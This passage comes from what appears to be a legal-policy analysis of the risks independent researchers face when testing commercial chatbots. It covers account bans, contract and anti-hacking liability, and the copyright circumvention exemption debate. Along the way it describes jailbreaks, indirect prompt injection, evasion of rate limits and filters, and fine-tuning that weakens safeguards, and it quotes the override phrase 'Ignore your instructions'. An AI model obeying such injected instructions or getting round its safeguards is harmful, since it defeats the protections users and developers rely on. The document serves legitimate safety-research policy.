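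The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of banned evaluators, but it did lead to a change that may help them. Under Antigravity's old terms, violations could end a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is Google's command-line tool for its models). *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Google had rewritten this by December 1. A user who violates the terms can now lose access to Antigravity, but the violation will have "no impact on your broader Google account", and Google promises in the terms to provide a way to appeal.

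An evaluator who loses a coding tool may have to end one study, but one who loses a Google account can also lose email, stored data and the logins to other services. The reaction in November shows how much people fear losing a whole account, and how that fear can spread from an incident that had another cause. Researchers who hear about a ban rarely learn the company's side of it.

Under the new terms, developers can also run Antigravity from inside other coding tools, which should make automated comparisons easier. According to Sharma, Google said that misusing Gemini would likewise disable only that service, not the rest of the account, and only after a warning.

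### What researchers say they avoid

We can't tell from these cases how many people decided not to test at all. Longpre et al. give the most detailed account of this deterrent effect in AI, drawing on themes from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They describe several ways fear of enforcement changes research, most of them less drastic than giving up.

Some researchers wait until someone else has done similar work without being punished, then stay close to what that person did. Others choose safer subjects. They may study relatively harmless attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images, because images are more likely to cause offense. A researcher might publish a good paper without mentioning that its subject was a second choice.

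The fear can also affect who hears about a flaw. Researchers who don't know what they may publish sometimes delay a finding or share it only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce, especially for the most sensitive findings. Companies differ in whether they answer reports and when they expect notice, and researchers disagree about whether to release the prompts they used. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI about research exemptions from its usage policies and received no reply.

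Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, lacked access or were deterred. It probably understates the problem, since the most frightened researchers are missing. But the people in these discussions were proposing a remedy, and may have been more likely to remember experiences that supported it. The themes Longpre and colleagues report are good evidence that these things happen, but we can't estimate how often, because they don't say how many people they spoke to or how many had changed a project.

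Longpre and colleagues found that most of this research concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. I would expect much of the same pattern even if no developer had ever suspended anyone, because free weights are attractive for many reasons and OpenAI had the best-known chatbot. A wish to avoid bans may also have contributed to Llama's popularity, since researchers can run it on their own computers.

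### The social media precedents

Longpre and colleagues also cite earlier conflicts between researchers and social media companies. New York University's Ad Observatory project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts, saying that the extension collected data in breach of its terms and put users' privacy at risk. The researchers replied that the volunteers had agreed to share the ads they saw.

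The closure also cut them off from Facebook's advertising archive and from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, which they were using in other work, including a study of vaccine misinformation. An account ban can thus stop several projects when the company objects to only one. The case is evidence of enforcement, but showing a chilling effect would require evidence that other researchers dropped their own plans after seeing what happened.

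In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access to platforms, surveyed researchers about X. Reuters reported that they described 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most respondents feared that X might sue them over their findings or their use of data.

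An Ars Technica headline overstated this result by saying that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit. The total of 104 counts projects, and the stalled ones might have resumed. X had also ended free access to its data tools earlier in 2023, which would have stopped many studies even without any fear of a lawsuit. People whose projects had suffered were probably more eager to respond, too.

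Even so, the survey counted what had happened to specific projects, which Longpre and colleagues did not attempt to do for AI. Its results strongly suggest that legal threats affect research. It is less clear how far these results apply to AI, because X had just sued a critic when the survey was conducted, and no AI developer in the cases above had done so.

### The studies that met no reprisal

Many researchers have published jailbreak studies of commercial models without apparent punishment. The Copyright Office lists several from 2023 and 2024. One tested ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Another, *Do Anything Now*, covered 13 kinds of forbidden request drawn mostly from OpenAI's usage policy.

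These papers show that the rules alone don't stop everyone, and they support Longpre and colleagues' remark that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They are weaker evidence that testing was safe for researchers, who rarely mention warnings in their papers and have good reason to keep quiet if they still need their accounts. Enforcement may also have changed since 2024.

Some of the people who warned about the chilling effect had published such work themselves. Daniel Kang, Yi Zeng, Ruoxi Jia and Peter Henderson all signed the paper by Longpre and colleagues and co-wrote studies on the Copyright Office's list. They weren't deterred from those studies, but they may have dropped other projects, and people at well-known universities can take risks that a student or a freelance journalist can't.

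The Copyright Office reviewed this evidence when it considered an exemption from Section 1201 for AI research. It recommended against one, partly because of "the absence of any concrete examples" of research that the law had deterred. This is a fair criticism of the claim about Section 1201, and the Office didn't require evidence of lawsuits or letters threatening them. But the criticism applies only to Section 1201. The Office also concluded that developers' control over closed systems inhibits research, regardless of copyright law.

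The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed the same record and accepted the statements of academics who said that Section 1201 deterred them, separately from the risk of suspension. The Office found those statements too vague. The two agencies disagree largely about how much proof of deterrence to require when people have reason not to record it.

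The published studies can't settle the matter because they miss teams that were scared off and teams that were suspended but didn't complain publicly. Suppose 200 teams consider testing a chatbot and 80 give up out of fear. The other 120 go ahead, and the developer suspends six, of which three complain in public. A reader of the literature would see only 120 teams, of which 117 appear to have had no trouble.

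A better survey would therefore have to cover people who might have tested a model, not only those who did. It could include, for example, every doctoral student in a group of computer security departments. Researchers would ask them which projects they had considered, which they had dropped, and whether they had dropped them for fear of a ban, fear of a lawsuit or another reason, such as money. Some people would still misremember or give the more flattering reason, but researchers could begin to estimate how many evaluations never took place.

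## Can breaking the terms lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge?

Breaking a developer's terms can lead to a lawsuit and, rarely, a criminal charge. If a researcher tests a chatbot from an account in good standing, a suit for damages would probably fail, and prosecution is very unlikely. The risk rises sharply for anyone who returns after the developer has closed their account and ordered them in writing to stay away.

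No US court appears to have ruled on a developer's claim against someone who evaluated its AI system without consent. The most relevant cases involve social networks, an online shop and a police database, and none of them fits a chatbot exactly.

### What a developer must prove to win damages

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their contracts. To win a breach of contract claim under that law, a company must show that a contract existed, that it kept its own side of the bargain or had an excuse for not doing so, that the other party broke the contract, and that the breach caused it loss. The terms forbid so much that an evaluator may struggle to deny the breach, but the developer would have difficulty proving that it lost anything as a result.

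X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the Center collected 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that the platform had banned and then readmitted. In February 2023, the Center reported that those accounts could bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X's terms forbade scraping (collecting data from a website automatically). X sought at least "tens of millions of dollars" for revenue it said it lost when advertisers reacted to the Center's publications.

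A federal judge in San Francisco, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024). He didn't decide whether the Center had broken the terms, because X had not identified any loss it could recover. X's lawyers conceded that none of the losses they claimed would have occurred if the Center had collected the posts and thrown them away, since all the claimed damage came from the Center's report.

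Breyer gave two reasons why X couldn't recover that money. First, contract law generally limits damages to losses the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made the contract. The Center joined Twitter in 2019, before Elon Musk bought it and readmitted banned users, so it could hardly have foreseen this dispute. X replied that users accept each new version of the terms by staying on the platform. Breyer answered that the foreseeability requirement would mean nothing if every policy change counted as foreseeable.

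The second reason is the First Amendment. A company that wants compensation for harm to its reputation normally has to sue for defamation, which requires a false statement and, for a public figure, proof that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Breyer held that X couldn't avoid those requirements by suing for breach of contract instead. He relied partly on a 1999 case in which an appeals court refused to make ABC compensate the supermarket chain Food Lion for sales it lost after the network broadcast an undercover investigation of the chain.

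The First Amendment argument protects AI evaluators better than the foreseeability argument. Someone who opens an account now to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice can easily foresee that the results might embarrass the developer. The phrase "reputational harms" even appears in Anthropic's consumer terms. The foreseeability argument is therefore weaker for these evaluators than it was for the Center, but the First Amendment argument is unaffected.

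A developer could instead try to recover the direct costs of the test. Planned Parenthood recovered security costs from activists who had used false identities to enter its conferences and secretly record staff, because it would have paid those costs even if the activists had never released a video. X made a similar claim late in its case, saying employees had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, investigating the scraping. Breyer found this implausible because the Center's report had explained which posts it collected and what tool it used. An evaluator who publishes a clear methods section also makes such a claim harder to sustain.

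Contract claims sometimes succeed. The data company hiQ collected LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analysis based on them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping and using fake profiles. Both sides then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on the conduct. hiQ was running a business on the data, so the case is a poor match for a university study, but fake profiles are also a familiar research method.

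A developer may want a court order more than money. Anthropic's consumer users have agreed that breaking the use restrictions would cause irreparable harm, which is one of the things a company must normally show to get such an order. A court could realistically order an evaluator to stop sending prompts, but it is much less likely to forbid publishing the results, because US courts very rarely block speech in advance.

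Copyright law offers another possible defense. Platforms lost three lawsuits over scraping in early 2024, one brought by Meta and two by X (Rub, 2024, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*). In the last of these, the court ruled that federal copyright law displaced X's contract claim. The result depended partly on X having only a non-exclusive license to its users' posts, according to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024). A developer that gives customers ownership of the model's answers might face the same obstacle if it tried to stop them from republishing those answers. This defense would not help against a ban on jailbreaks, which has little to do with copying.

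X has appealed Breyer's ruling. According to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X argues in its reply brief that Breyer turned an ordinary contract claim into a defamation claim that X never made. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on September 30, 2026. The Knight Institute's page *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the decision as pending.

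The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, wants the court to go further than Breyer and refuse to enforce terms of service against public-interest research at all. That would help evaluators far more than the present ruling, under which a researcher may still have broken the contract even if the developer can't collect anything for it, which gives the developer a good reason to close the account.

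### Suits meant to silence critics

Many states have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), suits that punish people for speaking about public issues. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue or from conduct that furthers such speech. The company must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the court strikes the claim and normally makes the company pay the defendant's legal fees.

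Breyer treated the Center's data collection as newsgathering, so the law covered the scraping as well as the report. He added that it didn't matter at the first step whether the Center had gathered the data improperly. By the same reasoning, the law should cover prompts sent to a chatbot for a published study of teenagers' safety. The developer would then have to explain early in the case what loss it had suffered.

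California's law does not apply to federal claims, so a developer could add a claim under the CFAA and keep that claim going. Some states have no such law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether these laws apply in federal court.

Even a successful defense can take years. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case almost eight months later, but the appeal was still open more than three years after the suit began. A nonprofit with free legal help can withstand a case that long, but a doctoral student who has to graduate may prefer to delete the data.

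### Can a contract forbid publishing the results?

The First Amendment argument is weaker if the contract itself forbids publication. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name, and his employer fired him. The Supreme Court let him sue for the broken promise. Breyer explains that the newspapers broke their promise by publishing, while the Center allegedly broke its contract by scraping, before it published. A researcher who agreed not to publish test results and then published them would be closer to the newspapers' position.

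The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 removes much of this danger for individuals. Congress passed it after businesses tried to punish customers for bad reviews, as when the online retailer KlearGear demanded $3,500 from a couple in Utah. The Act voids any term in a form contract that restricts or penalizes a customer's review. A form contract has standard terms that a business uses when selling or leasing something, and that the customer has no real chance to negotiate.

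Besides star ratings, the Act protects a "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a company's services, and a chatbot's failure rate fits that description well. A DeWitt clause against publishing benchmarks would therefore probably be void against an individual who pays for a chatbot subscription. Anthropic's clause on reputational harm would probably be void too if the company used it to punish an honest review.

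The Act has several gaps, however. It protects individuals who are parties to the contract, so it may not help a university that signs up for the API in its own name. It might not cover free accounts, because the company may not be "selling or leasing" anything. It also lets companies protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which could include a chatbot's hidden instructions. And it protects reviews but not the testing behind them, so it doesn't affect bans on jailbreaks and scripts.

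The Act therefore best covers the consumer account, which has harsher terms than the API. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general are its main enforcers. An individual could still raise the Act as a defense, because any clause it forbids is void from the start.

Older state law may also help. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court objected that the wording could mislead customers into thinking the ban came from an outside law. That principle is narrower than the one Congress later adopted, but the case involved benchmarks.

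### What counts as unauthorized access

The main offense in the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, is to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The law applies to almost any computer connected to the internet, including a developer's servers.

The first version covers outsiders, who have no right to use the computer, and the second covers insiders, who may use part of it but enter parts that are off limits to them. A researcher with a working chatbot account is an insider. Until 2021, appeals courts disagreed about whether insiders could commit the offense just by breaking a contract, such as a website's terms of service.

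*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the closest case to uninvited AI evaluation. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to find out whether hiring websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to create fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade, and sued the government to establish that it couldn't prosecute them. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms in this way wasn't a crime under the CFAA, then dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide. A researcher who poses as an unhappy teenager to test a chatbot does much the same thing. But the ruling came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

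The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court threw out his conviction because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason for using it. It held that someone exceeds authorized access by getting into files, folders or databases that are closed to them, and that misusing information they are allowed to see doesn't count.

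For most evaluators, this is the most important ruling. The developer gave them access by granting an account, so sending prompts for a forbidden purpose, such as "unsolicited safety testing", may break the contract but shouldn't break the anti-hacking law. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access under that law or whether a contract can as well.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a website open to everyone may have no gate at all. It thought that collecting public profiles was probably not access without authorization, even though LinkedIn had sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling helps people who study public web pages more than those who test chatbots through an account.

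The CFAA also punishes people who damage computers. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by legal scholars Albert and Penney and security researcher Siva Kumar, concludes that getting a model to reveal information is unlikely to count as damage. Slowing the service or corrupting its answers for other users could count, and the paper cites a case in which a labor union sent a company so many emails that its systems stopped working properly. The 2,000 prompts in the self-harm study would not do that, but a test of whether a chatbot crashes under heavy traffic might.

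### The $5,000 threshold

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost because the service was interrupted. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court said this definition focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

X also failed this test. It had brought a separate CFAA claim over data that the Center accessed through another organization's login to Brandwatch, a social media analysis service. Breyer ruled that neither X's internal investigation nor its legal fees resulted from technological harm. Nobody had altered or deleted the data, and the servers belonged to Brandwatch.

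A developer would have a somewhat better case, because the researcher uses the developer's servers. If its staff spent 60 hours at $100 an hour finding and closing a banned researcher's new accounts, the cost would be $6,000. In an earlier Facebook case that Breyer discusses, a magistrate judge accepted the cost of investigating a user, blocking him and sending him a letter, but the user had not contested it. It remains unsettled whether such costs count when no system has been harmed.

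The threshold applies to private suits. Prosecutors can charge the basic information offense as a misdemeanor without proving any loss, though the offense can be a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000.

### Returning after a ban

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the main reason to take a ban seriously. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social networks together. With its customers' permission, it used their Facebook logins to send messages promoting itself. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

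The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after the cease-and-desist letter did. The customers' permission made no difference because the platform could still revoke access, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. A banned researcher who borrows a colleague's login is in a similar position.

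The law is less clear when a company bans a user but sends no letter. Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, opened three more accounts after losing his first, and Midjourney initially let him use each of them. A lawyer could argue that the company gave him access again each time. But Southen knew that Midjourney had banned him, and a court might see the new accounts as a way around the ban. Power had received a letter and run into a technical block, so its case doesn't settle whether a ban alone would be enough.

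In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered this issue in a case about an AI product. Amazon had told Perplexity, an AI search company, that it did not want Perplexity's AI tools in its store. Perplexity released them anyway, in a browser called Comet whose assistant could shop for the user. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions about where to click. Only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon.

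In March 2026, a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, and the Ninth Circuit canceled the order. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The judges also relied on the rule that courts should resolve real doubt about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading might make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

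The Ninth Circuit's decision does little for a researcher who tests a chatbot directly, because the researcher is the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overturning it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The court left Amazon free to control those users' access through its terms of service.

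The ruling could be more useful to organizations that build testing tools. Suppose a nonprofit gives volunteers a browser extension that sends test questions to a chatbot from their own computers and accounts. If the developer objected, the nonprofit could argue that only the volunteers had accessed the chatbot. If the nonprofit collected their passwords and ran the test from its own servers, it would look much more like Power Ventures. In either case, the volunteers might be breaking their contracts.

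The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), warning that a broad reading of the CFAA would discourage research and journalism. The Ninth Circuit decided only how the CFAA and a similar California law applied to Perplexity's assistant, based on the evidence so far.

### Is a deceptive prompt a break-in?

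A jailbreak is harder to classify than an ordinary prompt because it defeats a safeguard. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues raised the general problem in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), before chatbots were common. Some of them had shown that small changes to a stop sign could make an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. They applied the CFAA to several examples of this kind and found it unclear whether the law covered them.

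A law broad enough to punish someone who tricks a driverless car might also cover a person who wears makeup to avoid facial recognition. Researchers who want to test a system's safety may therefore be unable to tell whether their work is legal.

*Van Buren* narrowed the law but did not settle the matter. Albert and colleagues find two ways to read the decision. One reading draws on passages where the Court writes about entering a closed part of a computer. On that reading, a jailbreak is probably lawful for someone with an account, because the user never leaves the prompt box. They compare the user to a thief who stands outside a closed door and talks the person inside into revealing a secret.

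Elsewhere the Court writes about obtaining information from areas that are "off limits". If the model or its hidden instructions count as a separate area, getting information out of them could exceed authorized access, even if the user only typed into the prompt box. Albert and colleagues think there is a reasonable case that even good-faith jailbreaking violates the CFAA, but they stress that courts could easily decide otherwise.

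Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, is more confident that it does. He argues that a model's restrictions are code, and that deliberately getting past them resembles getting past a login screen. He mainly compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and makes the website reveal private records. He thinks it makes little difference whether the forbidden information was already stored or the model generated it.

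That difference seems important, though, because a customer database holds particular records that are closed to the attacker, while a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is usually composing new text. It's hard to say what closed area that text came from. The Supreme Court's examples of such areas were files, folders and databases. The comparison with SQL injection works much better when a prompt extracts another customer's conversation or the developer's confidential instructions.

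Kilovaty also concedes that a safeguard may be too weak to count as a barrier, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump". A filter that users can bypass by rephrasing a question looks more like a speed bump, and many of the failures evaluators want to find are of this kind. But no court has explained how strong a safeguard has to be, and it would be odd if the law gave a developer more protection where it had already fixed a flaw than where it had left one open.

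In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and somebody else's AI system reads and follows them. Albert and colleagues note that the innocent user is then the one accessing the computer, which makes the attacker harder to prosecute under the CFAA. Evaluators can avoid involving an innocent user by planting the instructions on their own page and testing their own assistant, but they can't then argue that somebody else accessed the computer.

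Free speech may give researchers another defense. Albert and colleagues argue that a court might hesitate to punish a plain English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" as a harmful computer command, but they admit that a court could also treat the sentence as functional, like code, and protect it less. On balance, an account holder who jailbreaks a model to measure its safeguards has the better argument, especially after the Ninth Circuit's cautious reading of the law in the Perplexity case, but few universities would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

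Deception can also raise questions under fraud law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses researchers who give AI systems false information to test their safeguards, as adults do in the self-harm study when they write as teenagers. But federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and the researcher wants only an answer that any customer could receive.

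### What prosecutors have promised

The Justice Department's 2022 policy makes a federal charge over a jailbreak even less likely. Under it, prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security researchers, and they face limits on when they may charge someone with exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors must show that the computer is divided into areas by code or configuration, rather than by a contract, and that the defendant entered an area that was entirely closed to them. A safety filter that blocks some questions and lets others through doesn't fit that description well.

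The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or bind state prosecutors, and Albert and colleagues warn that the department could change it at any time. California's computer crime law sets no $5,000 minimum for private suits, and McCarthy describes it as broader than the CFAA. However, Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

The policy protects only security research, so researchers who study bias or bad medical advice can't count on it. They rarely need its protection while their accounts are open, because asking a chatbot ordinary questions isn't a federal crime. They need it most after a ban, when the CFAA becomes a real threat.

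In 2024 the department showed some interest in closing this gap, but it did not change its charging policy. Its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to support protection from Section 1201, the copyright law on technical locks, for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs. A senior official also said the department would revise its 2017 guide to vulnerability disclosure programs to cover AI.

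### The self-harm study before and after a ban

Suppose the developer closes the university researcher's account after 600 of the 2,000 prompts and sends a letter forbidding further use of its services. The researcher then opens a new account and sends the other 1,400. The table shows how each test applies to the prompts sent before and after the letter.

| Test | First 600 prompts | Next 1,400 prompts |
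|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Depends on the prompts and the developer's terms | Very likely, whatever the prompts ask |
| Damages | Weak claim if the loss comes from a true report | Still weak for the report; stronger for the cost of enforcing the ban |
| Court order to stop | Possible if the prompts break the terms | Much more likely |
| California's anti-SLAPP law | Should cover a contract claim | Should still apply, but the developer has a better chance of winning |
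| Consumer Review Fairness Act | May protect publication by a paying individual | May still protect publication, but not the return |
| CFAA: without authorization | No, because the account is valid | Probably yes under *Power Ventures* |
| CFAA: exceeds authorized access | No for ordinary prompts; disputed for jailbreaks | Hardly matters, because no authorization remains |
| CFAA: $5,000 loss in a private suit | Unlikely | Possible if courts count staff time |
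| Justice Department policy | Hardly needed for ordinary prompts | Uncertain, because the study may not be security research |

A cease-and-desist letter affects a researcher's legal position far more than the content of their prompts does. Under the CFAA, sending an ordinary question after receiving the letter is probably riskier than sending a jailbreak before it.

The researcher could stop at 600 prompts and publish those results with a wider margin of error, since the letter doesn't make the earlier access unauthorized. The researcher could also buy access to the same model through a cloud provider, under a separate contract. Whether that is safer depends on what the letter forbids and whose computers run the model, so the researcher should ask a lawyer before sending any more prompts.

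## Does bypassing a model's safeguards break copyright law's ban on circumvention?

Bypassing a model's safeguards probably doesn't violate the ban, according to the official who advises on exemptions from it. In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against exempting AI research from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Her main reason was that the usual ways of testing a chatbot don't appear to violate that law. Courts could disagree, and another federal agency already has on one point.

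### What Section 1201 forbids

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, when it feared that people would make and share perfect digital copies of films, music and software on a vast scale. Copyright owners were starting to put digital locks on their works, and the law made it illegal to break them. Someone can therefore violate Section 1201 without infringing any copyright, for example by decrypting a film for an otherwise lawful use. Copyright owners can sue, and some violations are crimes.

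The ban applies to anyone who circumvents a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The statute defines circumventing a measure as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise acting "to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply "information, or a process or a treatment" with the owner's authority to reach the work.

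A password meets the second definition because the user has to supply information to get in. The word "effectively" is misleading, because a measure that requires something like a key meets the definition even if it is easy to break.

A jailbreak is meant to get around a safeguard, but to prove that this is circumvention under copyright law, a developer would also have to show that the safeguard controls access to a copyrighted work.

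### How exemptions work

Congress also worried that the ban would stop people from using works lawfully, so it allowed temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses of particular classes of works for the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

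Anyone seeking an exemption must prove that the ban will, more likely than not, harm their lawful use of the works during those three years. The Register also considers how an exemption would affect research, criticism, and the works' availability and market. In 2000 only two exemptions passed. In 2024 Perlmutter recommended more than two dozen, including one for repairing the equipment that shops use to prepare food.

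One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it doesn't suit uninvited evaluation. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, but a chatbot runs on the developer's computers. The research must also concern a "security flaw or vulnerability", the same limit as in the Justice Department's charging policy.

### From bias to trustworthiness

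In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The petition included no draft rule, and Weiss did not take part in the public hearings.

Other groups soon asked for the exemption to cover not only bias but also other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The main groups were HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws; OpenPolicy; and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, including Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, joined them in March 2024. The academics preferred the term "trustworthiness" to "alignment", which the Council had used at first, because "trustworthiness" was more common and had a broader definition.

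The final draft of the proposed exemption is in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). It would have protected people who accessed a program solely to test an AI system in good faith for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". They would have had to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to make the system more trustworthy.

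Supporters of the proposed exemption modeled their draft on the exemption for security research and kept its condition that the researcher must lawfully acquire the device or have the operator's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out that someone who has the company's permission doesn't need an exemption. On a strict reading, the draft would have excluded most of the people it was meant to help.

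### The opposition and the government letters

Opponents of the exemption included an association of app makers, the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and trade groups for films, music, video games and news. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024), commenters warned that the exemption could lead to piracy and more cyberattacks.

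Manufacturers had begun to put AI into televisions and disc players, so the disc licensors worried that an exemption for any device that runs AI might let people break the encryption on films. Their objection to the drafting was reasonable but had little to do with chatbots. Perlmutter addressed it by considering only AI systems that companies offer as online services.

The opponents argued more convincingly that the researchers hadn't identified any lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the terms of service. Steven Englund, who represented the film, music, game and news groups at the April 2024 hearing, said the Office had no power to protect researchers from liability for breaking a contract.

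That April, the Justice Department sent a letter supporting the researchers. It argued that their work deserved the same kind of exemption as security research and warned that the existing exemption might not be broad enough. In May, Senator Mark Warner asked the Office to consider extending that exemption to safety flaws, "where safety includes bias and other harmful outputs". He also wanted clear signs of good faith. The two letters make a strong case that the research is valuable, which Perlmutter accepted, but a weaker case that Section 1201 prevents it.

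The supporters met with the Office on August 14. They agreed that terms of service are not a technological measure, but listed other barriers that they thought might be, such as filters and limits on use. As a fallback, they said they would welcome an explicit statement from the Office if it thought these barriers were not technological measures either. NTIA made the same request in September.

### Accounts and rate limits

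Perlmutter accepted that at least some of the software in an AI service is probably copyrighted and that the research is probably lawful. The petition failed because she didn't think Section 1201 was what prevented the research. She considered accounts, rate limits and safeguards in turn.

A login system is a clear example of an access control, and a researcher who hacked into one could violate Section 1201. But nobody in the proceeding proposed hacking a login system. The researchers wanted to use valid accounts in ways the terms forbid, or to open new accounts after a ban, as the artist Reid Southen had done at Midjourney. Perlmutter concluded that neither is circumvention, because the person still enters a valid password and the login system works as it should.

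Most trial courts that have considered the question agree. In 2004 a federal court in New York rejected a Section 1201 claim against a company that had entered another firm's system using a password the other firm had issued. In 2012 another New York court held that getting access to copyrighted material by deception isn't the kind of circumvention Congress had in mind.

NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) gives a practical reason for the same conclusion. If opening a new account counted as circumvention, anyone who rejoined an online service after a suspension could be liable under Section 1201, and ordinary disputes between websites and their users might become criminal matters.

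This is almost the reverse of the CFAA, under which returning after a cease-and-desist letter is especially risky. Perlmutter added that she was finding only that the practice fell outside Section 1201, not approving of it.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given period, were an easier question. Users don't have to supply anything like a key. They only have to slow down. Researchers who space out their requests are complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. Some researchers also send requests from changing network addresses, which looks more like evasion. Perlmutter doubted that this was circumvention either, though she had little evidence on the practice. She cited a 2016 case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain internet and cloud providers. The court rejected the claim because people could still reach the site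 through other providers.

### Safeguards

To stop a model from giving harmful answers, developers filter what users send and what the model sends back, add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and train the model to refuse certain requests. Perlmutter found that none of these safeguards effectively controls access to a work, because users don't need to supply any information or go through any process to use the system. They type a prompt, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer.

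She also noted how often safeguards make mistakes. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even though nobody was trying to evade them. In another, a set of safeguards blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests, but also 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones, in a sample of 200. These figures show that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts is blurred. The lack of any key is a better argument that a safeguard isn't an access control, because a lock that often fails can still be a lock under the statute.

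Perlmutter also thought that a jailbreak would not count as circumvention even if safeguards were access controls, because a service seems to process it in the same way as any other prompt. The filter still runs and the model's training still applies, but the prompt gets through. She reasoned similarly about accounts, since a banned user's new password also passes through a login system that is working normally.

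This part of the ruling is easier to dispute. The ordinary meanings of "avoid" and "bypass" fit a prompt written to get past a filter fairly well. The supporters had stressed that the definition of circumvention includes merely avoiding a measure, and Perlmutter conceded that jailbreaks may avoid the "intent" of the safeguards. She thought prompts that work by adding apparently random text came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even these impair the safeguards more than clever wording does.

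The academics also raised fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. Research in the record showed that this can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend to. Perlmutter thought a measure that people can undo by accident was unlikely to be an effective control.

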